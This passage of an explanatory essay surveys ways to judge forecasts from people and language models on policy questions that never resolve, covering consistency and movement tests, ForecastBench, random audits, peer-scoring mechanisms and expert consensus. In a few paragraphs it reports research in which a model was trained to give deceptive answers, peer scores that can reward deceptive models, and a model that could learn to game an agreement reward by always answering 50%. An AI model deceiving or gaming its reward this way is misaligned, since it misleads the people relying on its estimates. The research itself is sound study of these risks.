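How a judge asks for the probabilities also affects how consistent they are. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models were highly consistent about the outcomes of a single event, such as bitcoin ending the year above $200,000 or above $220,000. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) treats consistency within one chat as a weaker test than consistency across separate chats, and people consult models about policies in separate chats. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), one Qwen model's violation of the negation rule was 0.12 when it stated its probabilities in words and 0.29 when they came from its first output token.

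A consistent set of credences can still be badly wrong. Suppose one forecaster gives 95% to the own-wage elasticity being below zero, 85% to its being below −0.5 and 70% to its being below −1. Another gives 60%, 10% and 3% to the same claims. Both sets are consistent, so a consistency check can't show which is better, although Dube and Zipperer's median estimate of −0.13 fits the second far better. If credences in a set contradict each other, at least one is wrong, but the contradiction doesn't show which.

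### Changes of mind that follow a pattern

Suppose a model's credence is 70% and a new study is about to appear. If the model can predict that the study will raise its credence to 80%, it should give 80% now. A rational forecaster can expect to change their mind, but the possible new credences, weighted by their probabilities, must average to the present one. For example, the study might be equally likely to move the credence to 90% or 50%, which average 70%. Statisticians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

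Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turned this into a test that needs no outcomes. They measure the uncertainty in a credence p as p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. Movement is the squared change in the credence. In the example, uncertainty starts at 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. After the study, it is 0.09 if the credence rises to 90% and 0.25 if it falls to 50%, an average of 0.17. The expected reduction in uncertainty is therefore 0.04, which equals the movement of 0.2² = 0.04 in either case.

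They are equal on average for any rational forecaster. If p is the present credence and p′ the next one, some algebra gives

(p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)] = (1 − 2p)(p′ − p).

The left side is movement minus the reduction in uncertainty. The right side averages zero because p′ averages p, so movement and the reduction in uncertainty are equal on average. This also holds for their totals over many steps, and a judge can check it without knowing what the evidence was or whether the claim is true.

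A model will fail the test if its probability keeps changing without becoming more certain. If the probability swings between 70% and 40%, each swing adds 0.09 of movement. After ten swings it is back at 70%, with 0.9 of movement and no reduction in uncertainty. A rational forecaster who starts at 70% can expect at most 0.21 of movement, however long they wait. But chance can produce a lot of movement on one question, so Augenblick and Rabin recommend the standard version of their test only for data with at least 3 units of total movement. If a typical change is 10 points, that takes about 300 changes.

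Among more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events, the movement in forecasts exceeded the reduction in uncertainty by about 20%. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) help explain why in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*. In their experiment, people underreacted to strong evidence but treated the weakest evidence as about twice as informative as it was. Betting and financial markets likewise moved too much when the outcome was far off and too little when it was close. Evidence on disputed policies is often weak, so forecasts about them seem more likely to move too much than too little.

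The test also misses some errors. The term 1 − 2p is zero at 50%, so a forecaster who always moves from 50% to 75% will pass, even though the change is predictable. A model whose credence stays at 95% regardless of the evidence will also pass, because both its movement and its reduction in uncertainty are zero.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, looked for predictable changes in a model's credence as it reasons about a question. Their score is the slope from regressing each change in credence on the credence before it. A positive slope means that high credences tend to rise and low ones to fall, which they call belief entrenchment. A negative slope means that credences tend to return towards the middle.

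They tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on questions from prediction sites, posts from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and decisions to accept or reject research papers. Another language model read their reasoning and estimated their credence at each stage. When the models reasoned step by step, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions had a positive score. The average score was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for ChangeMyView. A score of 0.103 means that two credences 50 points apart move about 5 points further apart with each step of reasoning. When two copies of a model debated the forecasting questions, most scores were slightly negative and none was statistically significant.

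On the forecasting questions, setups with scores further from zero had worse Brier scores. No such link appeared for the research papers, possibly because acceptance decisions are a noisy measure of a paper's quality.

Their method understates this entrenchment because the judge makes errors in reading the model's credence. Suppose the credence is always 70%, but the judge reads it as 65% or 75% at random. The next reading will tend to be lower after a 75% and higher after a 65%, so the regression will show a negative slope although the credence never changed. *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that if such errors have variance σ² and the true credences have variance V, a rational agent's slope will be about −σ²/(V + σ²) instead of zero. The errors also add 2σ² to the movement at each step. With errors of 5 points,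 that is 0.005, half of what a real change of 10 points would add.

Using the previous reading corrects the slope, because that reading's error doesn't affect the latest change. Subtracting the noise, estimated from how often consecutive changes reverse each other, corrects the movement. On a simulated rational agent, the correction changed the slope from −0.035 to 0.002, which is indistinguishable from zero.

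After correcting for noise, Akke and colleagues found that five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, overreacted to data when choosing chemistry and protein experiments. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the Martingale Score results, because those came from models that were reasoning without new data. A model might become more fixed in its view of the minimum wage as it thinks longer and then overreact to the next study, but neither paper tested models on policy evidence.

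Repeating a question can also change the answer. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 answer the same question many times in a row. Its probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then settled. A judge should therefore ask several times before treating a difference between answers as a real change in the model's estimate. Settled probabilities show only that the model's answers have become consistent, and they may still be far from the truth.

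### A record on other questions

If a model has a good record on questions that resolve, that might be a reason to trust it on questions that don't. The largest public record is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Its questions about future events come from prediction sites such as Metaculus (market questions) or are generated from databases of things such as prices and economic statistics (dataset questions).

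The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. A system from the company Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. Earlier in the year, the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* found that superforecasters led by 0.017 Brier points, equal to about a year of progress at the models' recent rate.

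Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the comparison because the superforecasters last made predictions for ForecastBench in 2024. They and the latest models have answered none of the same questions, so the institute has to adjust their scores for question difficulty. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters still lead individual bots on Metaculus.

A more important objection for policy is that a system can do well on ForecastBench's market questions by staying close to the current market price, which ForecastBench gives its forecasters. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that 442 of the forecasters with enough resolved questions had done worse than that price, and that none had reliably beaten it. A policy question that will never resolve has no such price to copy, because a market on it couldn't pay out. Like the budget offices' records, ForecastBench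 also mostly tests forecasts of what will happen rather than estimates of what a policy causes.

Some evidence suggests that calibration carries over between tasks. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen model on about 52,000 forecasting questions written from news articles. Its calibration also improved on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, and on GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, which test knowledge and reasoning in many subjects. Its forecasts about events up to 2028 became more consistent, by 44% on a measure based on guaranteed betting profits and 19% on a statistical measure, although the training didn't target consistency. This suggests that calibration is partly a general skill that models can learn, but SimpleQA, GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro have answer keys that few people dispute.

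Human forecasters' track records are of limited help with questions that resolve slowly. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part in a tournament on long-term risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored them on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. The wait was longer than in most tournaments, but still only about three years.

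Superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on questions that resolved quickly. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers explain in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the tournaments that identified them used questions that would resolve soon and that question writers judged to have between a 10% and a 90% chance of a yes. Tetlock, who led that research, and his co-authors say nobody has tested whether the same methods of choosing and training forecasters work for rare, extreme events. Claims about policy effects are usually less extreme, but they differ from the tournament questions in other ways.

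Relying on a record from other questions requires the assumption that, at each level of credence,

share true among claims that resolve = share true among claims that don't.

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 70% to each of 100 policy claims, 60 of them resolve, and 42 of those are true. The model is perfectly calibrated on the resolved claims. But the share of all 100 claims that are true could be anywhere from 42%, if none of the other 40 is true, to 82%, if all of them are. The model's record can't narrow that range unless the resolved and unresolved claims are alike.

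A model that is well calibrated on questions that resolve may be poorly calibrated on politically disputed questions that don't. Questions often stay open because the effect is small or because researchers distrust every available comparison, and a model that is well calibrated about large, clear effects could be overconfident about these. The text a model learned from may also overrepresent one side of a dispute. Training the model to sound balanced on political subjects could pull its credences towards 50% even when the evidence is strong. Training on outcomes can't directly correct either distortion on questions that never resolve.

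The Martingale Score study offers some evidence that models behave differently on disputed questions. When models reasoned step by step, they showed more entrenchment on ChangeMyView than on forecasting questions in all 18 comparisons, each of which kept the model and instructions the same. A judge could test the assumption further by comparing a model's calibration on two sets of settled policy questions, one politically disputed and one not. This test would still leave out disputes that nobody has settled.

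### Settling a few questions at random

Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives policy effects as an example of something a decision-maker usually can't verify. But forecasters only need to know that someone might check. Suppose they give credences on 200 policy claims, and a funder then draws ten at random and pays for a thorough study of each. Every claim has a 5% chance of selection. A forecaster who believes q and states p faces an expected Brier penalty of

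0.05 × [q(1 − q) + (p − q)²].

Multiplying the penalty by 0.05 doesn't change which p makes it lowest, so the forecaster still does best by stating p = q. The forecaster can't know in advance which ten claims the funder will draw, so it is best to report honestly on all 200, including the 190 that nobody will study.

The incentive is weak, though, because someone who believes 70% and states 90% adds only 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.002 to their expected penalty. Making the penalty 20 times as large restores the full incentive, as in the lottery that the organizers of the replication markets proposed. But Lehmann notes that proper scoring rules guarantee honesty only from people who care solely about their average payment. Cautious people facing a small chance of a large loss may move their answers towards 50%. The expected reward also has to be worth the effort of thinking about the question.

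The chance that a forecast is selected for checking must not depend on the credence the forecaster states. If the funder checks only credences above 80%, someone who believes 85% can state 79% and face no penalty. The funder should therefore set the chances before collecting forecasts and make the draw afterwards.

The studies also have to settle the claims they test. Suppose a study gives a clear answer 80% of the time if a claim is true but only 40% of the time if it is false, and the funder cancels the score when the answer is unclear. A forecaster who believes 70% should then reason that, among the cases that count, the claim is true with probability

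0.7 × 0.8 / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4) ≈ 82%,

and would do best by stating 82%. This could easily happen with policy research, because a study of a programme that does nothing often can't rule out a small effect. Settling every audited claim, including the unclear ones, avoids this distortion. If the verdicts may be wrong, the funder can use the corrected Brier score, provided the studies' error rates are known.

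Random audits can also measure calibration. Because a lottery picks the claims to audit, the judge doesn't have to assume that they are like the rest. But ten studies would catch only severe miscalibration. If the forecaster gave 70% to all 200 claims, the share of audited claims that are true would have a standard error of about 14 percentage points.

Payments don't motivate a language model, but a developer could use audit scores as training rewards or as a test. Either way, the lottery has to include the kinds of claims that people will ask the model about. A funder can commission a trial of a job-training programme, but not of a country's decision to join a currency union twenty years ago. Even a perfect audit of the claims that can be tested measures the model's accuracy only on those claims.

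## Can forecasters be scored against one another instead of the truth?

When nobody can settle a claim, a judge can still compare forecasts with one another. This is called peer scoring, and it requires neither a study nor an outcome. Proxy and surrogate scores do this by treating other people's forecasts as a noisy stand-in for the truth. Other methods are designed to pay forecasters in a way that makes honest reporting their best strategy.

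### Why paying for agreement hides information

The simplest method, output agreement, rewards people for giving the same answer. Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish used it in a 2004 computer game in which two players saw the same picture and scored if their labels matched. Lehmann gives the example of a player who recognizes an Iberian lynx but is more likely to score by typing "lynx", because the other player probably won't recognize the species.

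The same thing happens with probabilities. Say two economists both start at 50% on a claim about a policy, and each privately reads one study that points the right way 80% of the time. If the first economist's study supports the claim, their credence rises to 80%. The second economist's study will then support it with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so the first economist expects the second to say, on average,

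0.68 × 80% + 0.32 × 20% ≈ 61%.

If the judge penalizes the squared distance between the two forecasts, the first economist does best by stating 61%, which leaves out nearly two-thirds of what they learned from the study. If the second economist reasons the same way, the first should state 54%. If both keep adjusting, they end up at 50%, where they started, so paying forecasters for agreement brings out only what everyone already knows.

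### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

In 2004 Drazen Prelec proposed a cleverer payment, the Bayesian truth serum. Each person answers a question and also predicts how many others will give each answer. The score for an answer is

ln(actual share giving it / average predicted share),

where the average is a geometric mean. A second score rewards accurate predictions of the shares. An unpopular answer can therefore win, so long as it is more common than people predicted.

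Suppose 30% of economists will conclude that a policy works if it does, and 10% will if it doesn't. All of them start out 50% confident that it works. An economist who concludes that it works should then be 75% confident and predict that 25% of the others will conclude the same. One who concludes that it doesn't work should predict that about 19% of the others will conclude that it does.

| | If the policy works | If it doesn't |
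| --- | --- | --- |
| Share answering yes | 30% | 10% |
| Average predicted share | 20.4% | 19.3% |
| Score for answering yes | 0.38 | −0.66 |
| Score for answering no | −0.13 | 0.11 |

The economist who concluded yes expects a score of 0.75 × 0.38 − 0.25 × 0.66 ≈ 0.12 from saying so and −0.07 from saying no. The honest answer therefore has the higher expected score, even though this economist knows that most colleagues will disagree. Under output agreement, saying no would have had the higher expected score.

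The arithmetic works only if everyone starts from the same 50% and expects everyone else to be honest. Lehmann notes that in published data people often start from very different probabilities. The method also requires a fixed list of answers, so a judge would have to sort numerical forecasts into bands, which can produce strange scores. In one study of energy prices, experts who predicted that oil prices in Australia would rise by 11% to 25%, or by more than 50%, would have earned high scores, while those who predicted a rise in between would have earned a negative one.

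### Predicting another group's median

Karger and colleagues proposed a simpler method, reciprocal scoring, for questions such as how many lives a mask mandate saves. Each forecaster predicts the median forecast of a separate group of forecasters with strong records. If a forecaster expects that group to work hard and get close to the truth, their best guess at its median is their own best guess at the truth.

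But forecasters who agree on a lazy guess score just as well as those who agree on a careful estimate. In Karger and colleagues' example, three people estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize if they agree. They could all say zero, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling. Karger and colleagues argue that if everybody knows at least one person will do the work, the others have to do it too. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* points out that the reverse also holds, because if a tournament has many poor forecasters, the good ones will predict the poor forecasters' answer.

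Private knowledge is still a problem. Karger and colleagues propose using big teams to address it. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But on average only five will find it, and they can't move the median of 50 forecasts much unless they persuade their teammates.

Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 with 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast ten things that would be known by the end of the month, such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. One group competed for prizes based on the real outcomes, and another for prizes based on how close their forecasts were to those of 17 superforecasters. In a third group, prizes went to people drawn at random. The table shows the errors of participants' best guesses, in standard deviations relative to the third group's average, so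 lower is better.

| Group | People | Median error | Average error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prizes at random | 433 | −0.34 | 0.00 |
| Scored on outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.18 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.12 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.83 |

The planned test found no significant difference between reciprocal and outcome-based scoring (p = 0.40), and both groups did better than the group with no incentive to be accurate. This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the two methods are equivalent. On average, reciprocal scoring produced two-thirds of the improvement that outcome-based scoring did. The gap of 0.06 between them has a standard error of about 0.07, so reciprocal scoring could lose none of the benefit or most of it.

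The study provides little evidence about calibration. Participants gave their 5th, 25th, 75th and 95th percentiles as well as their medians, and reciprocal scoring did slightly worse on a measure that used all five numbers (p = 0.03). But this measure adds up the squared distance of each percentile from the outcome, which penalizes forecasters for reporting their uncertainty. In Karger and colleagues' own example, someone forecasts New York's temperature with percentiles of 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 degrees. If the temperature turns out to be 75, the penalty is 1,125, whereas it would have been only 125 if the forecaster had given 80 for all five percentiles.

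The second group had to predict the forecasts of superforecasters who were competing for prizes based on real outcomes. So the study shows that people work about as hard to predict a group with an incentive to be accurate as they do to predict real outcomes. The reference group doesn't have that incentive when a policy question never resolves.

### Ranking 13 COVID-19 policies

Karger and colleagues then used reciprocal scoring on questions with no answer. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated that year's US deaths from COVID-19, first with no sudden change of policy, then under each of 11 policies and two combinations of policies. Each forecaster's bonus depended on how close their estimates were to the other team's median.

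The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Both thought a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order would together save the most lives, over 40,000 on the pooled forecasts. They expected the least from a $20 billion prize for a vaccine. Later research supported their view that banning large gatherings and tracing contacts would do comparatively little, but its findings were less favourable to stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters ranked as the best single policy.

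Two teams can agree without being right, especially if they read the same things. Astral Codex Ten praises the method but says that even a perfect match with the best study of these policies wouldn't be very impressive, because the forecasters could have found that study and copied it. Karger and colleagues cite the same study when they explain how they chose the policies, so the forecasters may well have known it.

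One forecast in the exercise did resolve. The median forecast of deaths without new policies was 280,000, and the United States reported just under 379,000. That error is more than twice the largest effect the teams attributed to any policy. It doesn't invalidate the ranking, but people who underestimated deaths probably also underestimated how many each policy would prevent.

In an anonymous survey, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they sometimes hadn't, and estimated that their reports differed from their beliefs by about 15% on average.

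### A market that pays out on its own last forecast

The self-resolving market that Srinivasan and colleagues designed is a prediction market that can pay out without an outcome. It works like this:

1. Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts, adds what they know, and states a probability.
2. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability. At 2%, it will last for 50 forecasts on average.
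3. When it closes, the last forecast, r, becomes the reference.
4. Everyone except the last few earns a score for improving on the forecast before theirs. If the previous forecast was p and theirs is q, they get r ln(q/p) + (1 − r) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)].
5. The last few get a flat fee.

The final forecaster has seen everyone else's forecast and so should know the most. Nobody knows in advance who that will be.

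The flat fee is needed because a forecaster can influence later forecasters. Suppose an economist with one 80%-reliable study arrives when the market is at 50% and can state either 80% or 95%. Each later forecaster has another 80%-reliable study and believes the earlier forecasts. The table gives the economist's expected payment.

| Number of later forecasters | Honest 80% | Exaggerated 95% |
| --- | --- | --- |
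| 1 | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

With one later forecaster, exaggerating scores better than honesty. That person believes the exaggerated 95% and moves close to certainty, and the formula rewards agreement on a near-certain answer. Six new studies remove most of the exaggeration's effect, and honesty then scores better. So the market should score people only against a reference far enough ahead.

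This is where the assumptions matter. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest, under these conditions:

- All forecasters are rational, care only about their average payment, and know this about one another.
- They share a prior, so they would all give the same probability if they had the same information.
- Different pieces of private information lead to different probabilities, so others can work out what a forecaster knows.
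- Once the truth is fixed, one person's information says nothing about another's.
- Everyone's information is worth something, and nobody's is conclusive.

The second and fourth are hard to believe for policy disputes. Economists who disagree about the minimum wage have mostly read the same papers and still disagree, so they don't share a prior. Their information isn't independent either. If all six later forecasters in the table relied on the same study, and each allowed for that, they would count as one forecaster, and exaggerating would again improve a forecaster's score.

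The design does deal with one weakness of output agreement. If everybody repeats the same number, they earn nothing because nobody has improved on the previous forecast.

### Little evidence from people

Lehmann reviewed more than 25 payment schemes of this kind in 2025, called the evidence for them "sparse and weak", and concluded that nobody can recommend them yet for science, policy or business. Most of the schemes are too complicated to explain to the people they are meant to motivate.

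Many of the apparent tests therefore measure the effect of telling people that honest answers will earn the most, without explaining the formula. This often makes answers more honest. In one experiment, people who had to donate gave away 44% of their earnings, while people answering hypothetically said they would give 77%. Those who were told that the truth serum would reward honesty said 47%. But the result would presumably have been the same with any other formula, or with none.

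When people do understand the payments, they may exploit them. In 2014, Gao and co-authors had online workers play a simple peer-scoring game repeatedly and showed them what each combination of answers would earn. The players soon coordinated on false answers that paid more, and workers paid a flat fee were more truthful. This was a harsh test of peer scoring because cheating was easy and answering honestly took no effort.

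A fairer test comes from an experiment in which people guessed which of two boxes was correct and could do extra unpaid work to draw marbles from that box. Those who bet on other people's guesses did more of this work than those with no accuracy incentive, but less than those who bet on the truth.

Lehmann describes two experiments on self-resolving markets, both with simpler designs than Srinivasan and colleagues'. In one, participants predicted the share of black balls in an urn, and the market was as accurate as an ordinary one. But few participants passed the comprehension check, so they may not have noticed a difference between the two markets. The other experiment had only 78 participants, and their forecasts on yes-or-no questions were no better than chance.

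Peer scores may be more useful as a supplement. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose adding them to ordinary accuracy scores for questions about the distant future. Lehmann reports a test of a similar idea on two old forecasting tournaments. In one, peer scores on open questions identified the skilled forecasters earlier than track records on settled questions did, but in the other they hardly helped.

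### When the forecasters are language models

Language models could make peer scoring very quick, since a judge can ask a dozen of them for forecasts in a minute. But they learn from much the same text and tend to make the same mistakes.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine leading models from seven families judge how sentences relate to each other, and found that the nine were worth about two independent votes. The formula for related questions gives an average correlation of about 0.44 for that result. Using more accurate models may not reduce the correlation, because *Correlated Errors in Large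 Language Models* (2025) found that their errors were more correlated.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found that on 568 settled Metaculus questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 it cites for people. This figure probably overstates how much bias the models share, because the paper defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome. By that definition, two forecasters who always say 50% have perfectly correlated errors, even though they share only ignorance. A clearer sign of shared bias is that all three models overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

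Mixing models from different companies seems an obvious remedy. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why it may not help much. If each of two models accepts a share p of false claims, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share that both accept is

p² + ρp(1 − p).

If two models are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong 1% of the time. That rises to 4.2% if their errors have a correlation of 0.36, which Gorbett and colleagues found for models from the same family, and to 3.3% at 0.26, which they found for models from different families. In their data, mixing families reduced shared mistakes from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims under one method of reading the models' internal activity, but raised them from 8.4% to 8.9% under another. The accuracy of the individual models mattered more than whether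 the families were mixed.

They also extend the negation check to pairs of models. If two models each accept both a claim and its opposite, they must have made the same mistake. In their example, two models share ten errors across 100 pairs of a claim and its opposite, and the check detects six. In the other four, both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, so the check can't distinguish these cases from ones where both models are right.

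Copies of one model are the extreme case. Two copies with the same prompt will give much the same probability without communicating, so reciprocal scoring would give them nearly perfect scores whatever that probability was. Thomas Schelling argued that people often coordinate by picking whatever stands out, and *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) examines this idea for language models. For a disputed policy, the number that stands out might be 50%. If a developer used agreement as a training reward, a model could learn to answer 50% every time, which would give every copy a perfect score.

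### Peer scoring tested on models

Researchers have begun to try more careful versions. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) applies Prelec's score to groups of 64 responses, as a training reward meant to stop a model from telling users what they want to hear. In a larger test, *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) score a model's answer by how much it helps a third model, the "expert", predict another model's answer. If reading the first model's answer raises the probability the expert gives the other answer from 20% to 40%, the first model scores ln(0.4/0.2) ≈ 0.69. The idea is that someone who understands a problem can often predict where others will go wrong, but those others usually can't predict that person's answers.

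Qiu and colleagues trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer scores, using an expert model about one-sixtieth its size and no answer key, and it regained most of its lost accuracy. It recovered less when a model 50 times larger than the expert judged the answers directly instead.

The correlation between peer scores and actual accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.75 in physics, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. This is discouraging for policy questions, which depend heavily on knowing and weighing evidence and so may be closer to the subjects where the method failed. Results also varied with the choice of expert. Across individual answers, the correlation with correctness was 0.19 for an expert with half a billion parameters and −0.16 for one with 7 billion.

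The method can also reward deception when enough participants are deceptive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert and four participants, the deceptive participants earned more than the honest ones once they made up half the group. The method was more resistant to this with a much smaller expert. An honest mistake shared by half the models might well have the same effect, since their answers would help to predict one another.

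A judge could make copies of a model somewhat more independent by giving each one different studies to read. That would work best for a new policy, such as a law first evaluated after the model's training cutoff. On the minimum wage, the copies have all been trained on the same three decades of argument. Before relying on any of these scores, a developer could compute them for questions with known results, such as those from Vivalt's 36 papers, and check whether the scores rank the models in the same order as the models' actual errors do.

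## Is predicting what experts will conclude the same as predicting the truth?

Predicting what experts will conclude is not the same as predicting the truth, because experts can accept a false claim. *A Social Psychological Model of Scientific Practices* gives the example of the once widespread belief that stress causes ulcers. A forecaster therefore needs two probabilities, one that the claim is true and one that experts will accept it by a given date. People may be tempted to score the first against expert opinion, because economists may never settle whether a particular minimum wage rise cut employment, but a survey in 2031 can still show how many of them believe it did.

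### How the two probabilities are related

Let p be the credence that a claim is true. Let t be the chance that experts accept it by the date if it is true, and f the chance that they accept it if it is false. The probability of acceptance, c, is then

c = p × t + (1 − p) × f.

The first term covers the case in which the claim is true and experts accept it, and the second covers the case in which it is false and they accept it anyway. Suppose experts accept 80% of true claims and 30% of false ones. A forecaster with a credence of 90% should forecast acceptance with probability

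0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75.

The other 25% includes both the chance that experts will accept the opposite claim and the chance that they will still be divided when the date arrives. If experts accept the original claim, the forecaster's credence should rise to 0.72/0.75 = 96%. If they don't, it should fall only to 0.18/0.25 = 72%.

Anyone who knows t and f can recover the credence from the forecast of acceptance:

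p = (c − f) / (t − f).

Here the formula gives 0.45/0.5 = 90%. But it divides by the gap between the two rates, so a small gap magnifies any error in c. An error of 2 points in c becomes an error of 4 points in p when the rates are 80% and 30%, and 20 points when they are 60% and 50%. If the rates are equal, acceptance is no evidence of truth and the formula divides by zero.

Not knowing the rates is a bigger problem. The table shows what a 75% forecast of acceptance implies under four pairs of rates.

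| Experts accept a true claim | Experts accept a false claim | Implied credence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 30% | 90% |
| 80% | 50% | 83% |
| 90% | 60% | 50% |
| 95% | 70% | 20% |

To estimate the rates, a judge needs claims whose truth became clear from something other than expert opinion, and policy research has few of them. As with the error rates of studies, average rates may not fit a particular claim, because both rates are higher when most experts already lean towards the claim.

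### The case for consensus

A forecast of expert opinion can at least be scored when the next survey comes out, even if the evidence is still in dispute. *Consensus among economists 2020* (Geide-Stevenson and La Parra Perez, 2021) reports the latest in a series of surveys that have put many of the same statements to members of the American Economic Association roughly every ten years. It drew 1,436 usable responses.

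Consensus also pools what many people know. If 101 experts each have a 60% chance of being right and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. Experts in five years will also have five more years of data. Astral Codex Ten describes a chain of markets built on this idea, in which people bet now on a market's price in five years, then bet on its price five years after that, and so on until the answer is known. That could work for a question like whether America's GDP will exceed China's in 2100, but a chain about a policy's effect on employment would end in another opinion rather than a known answer.

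In *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce defined truth as the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate". His example was the speed of light. Astronomers and physicists measured it in very different ways, and their results moved closer together as their methods improved.

Peirce's definition gives little support to a survey in 2031, however. He conceded that human perversity could delay agreement indefinitely, or even lead everyone to accept an arbitrary claim for as long as the human race lasts. That would not make the claim true, because he defined truth as what investigation would reach if people carried it far enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pragmatic Theory of Truth* (2019) explains that his account doesn't require actual unanimity or an actual end to inquiry. Peirce also thought it unphilosophical to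 assume that investigation could never answer a given clear question, and pointed out that people had recently learned what stars are made of. He might have said the same about wages in Miami in 1981, but nobody can score a forecast against what economists would conclude after unlimited investigation.

### What moves experts besides evidence

Some experts work for institutions with a stake in the answer. *Fifty shades of QE* (Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues, 2021) compared 54 studies of the effects of quantitative easing (QE), in which a central bank buys bonds on a large scale to stimulate the economy. All the central bank papers reported a statistically significant effect on output, but only half of the academic papers did. Central bank researchers who found larger effects also had better careers afterwards. An estimate one standard deviation higher was associated with about half a step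 up in rank.

This doesn't prove that careers shaped the findings, because economists who believe in such policies may be more likely to join a central bank. In *Fifty Shades of QE Revisited* (2023), Martin Weale, a former member of the Bank of England's interest-rate committee, and Tomasz Wieladek also showed that some of the results lose statistical significance when outliers get less weight. Fabo and colleagues reply that there is no reason to discount those outliers, because most come from influential central bank papers in respectable journals. Whatever the cause of the difference, 60% of the authors worked mainly for central banks, so a poll of everyone who had published on QE would largely survey people judging their employers' policy.

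The evidence on politics is weaker. *Ideological Bias in Estimates of the Impact of Immigration*, an earlier version of Borjas and Breznau's disputed study, reports that other participants gave lower marks to the methods of teams with strong views on immigration. That suggests peer review can catch some slanted work. But the effect of ideology on the teams' estimates disappears when Auspurg and Brüderl include the four teams that the coding had excluded. It also disappears when they use the outcome measure and weights from the earlier paper on the same data.

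Publication habits can lead experts to accept a false claim even if they have no stake in it. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2016) models a field that keeps testing a claim until its members are nearly sure either way. Suppose tests support a false claim 5% of the time and a true one 60% of the time, and journals publish every positive result but only a tenth of the negative ones. If the claim is false, 1,000 tests will produce about 50 positive results and 950 negative ones, and journals will publish all 50 positives and 95 of the negatives. About a third of the published papers will therefore support the false claim.

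Readers who don't allow for the missing studies will treat each positive paper as 0.60/0.05 = 12 to 1 evidence for the claim, and each negative paper as 0.95/0.40 ≈ 2.4 to 1 evidence against it. One positive and two negative papers together roughly double the odds that these readers give the claim. More research therefore makes them more confident in a false claim, and requiring more papers before accepting it doesn't help.

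The assumption about journals is plausible. In a set of antidepressant trials that Nissen and colleagues cite, 37 of 38 positive studies were published as positive, but only 3 of 24 negative ones were published as negative. The danger shrinks if journals become more likely to publish negative results once a claim is widely believed, because those results are then surprising. In the model, true claims are almost always accepted, so publication bias mainly raises f.

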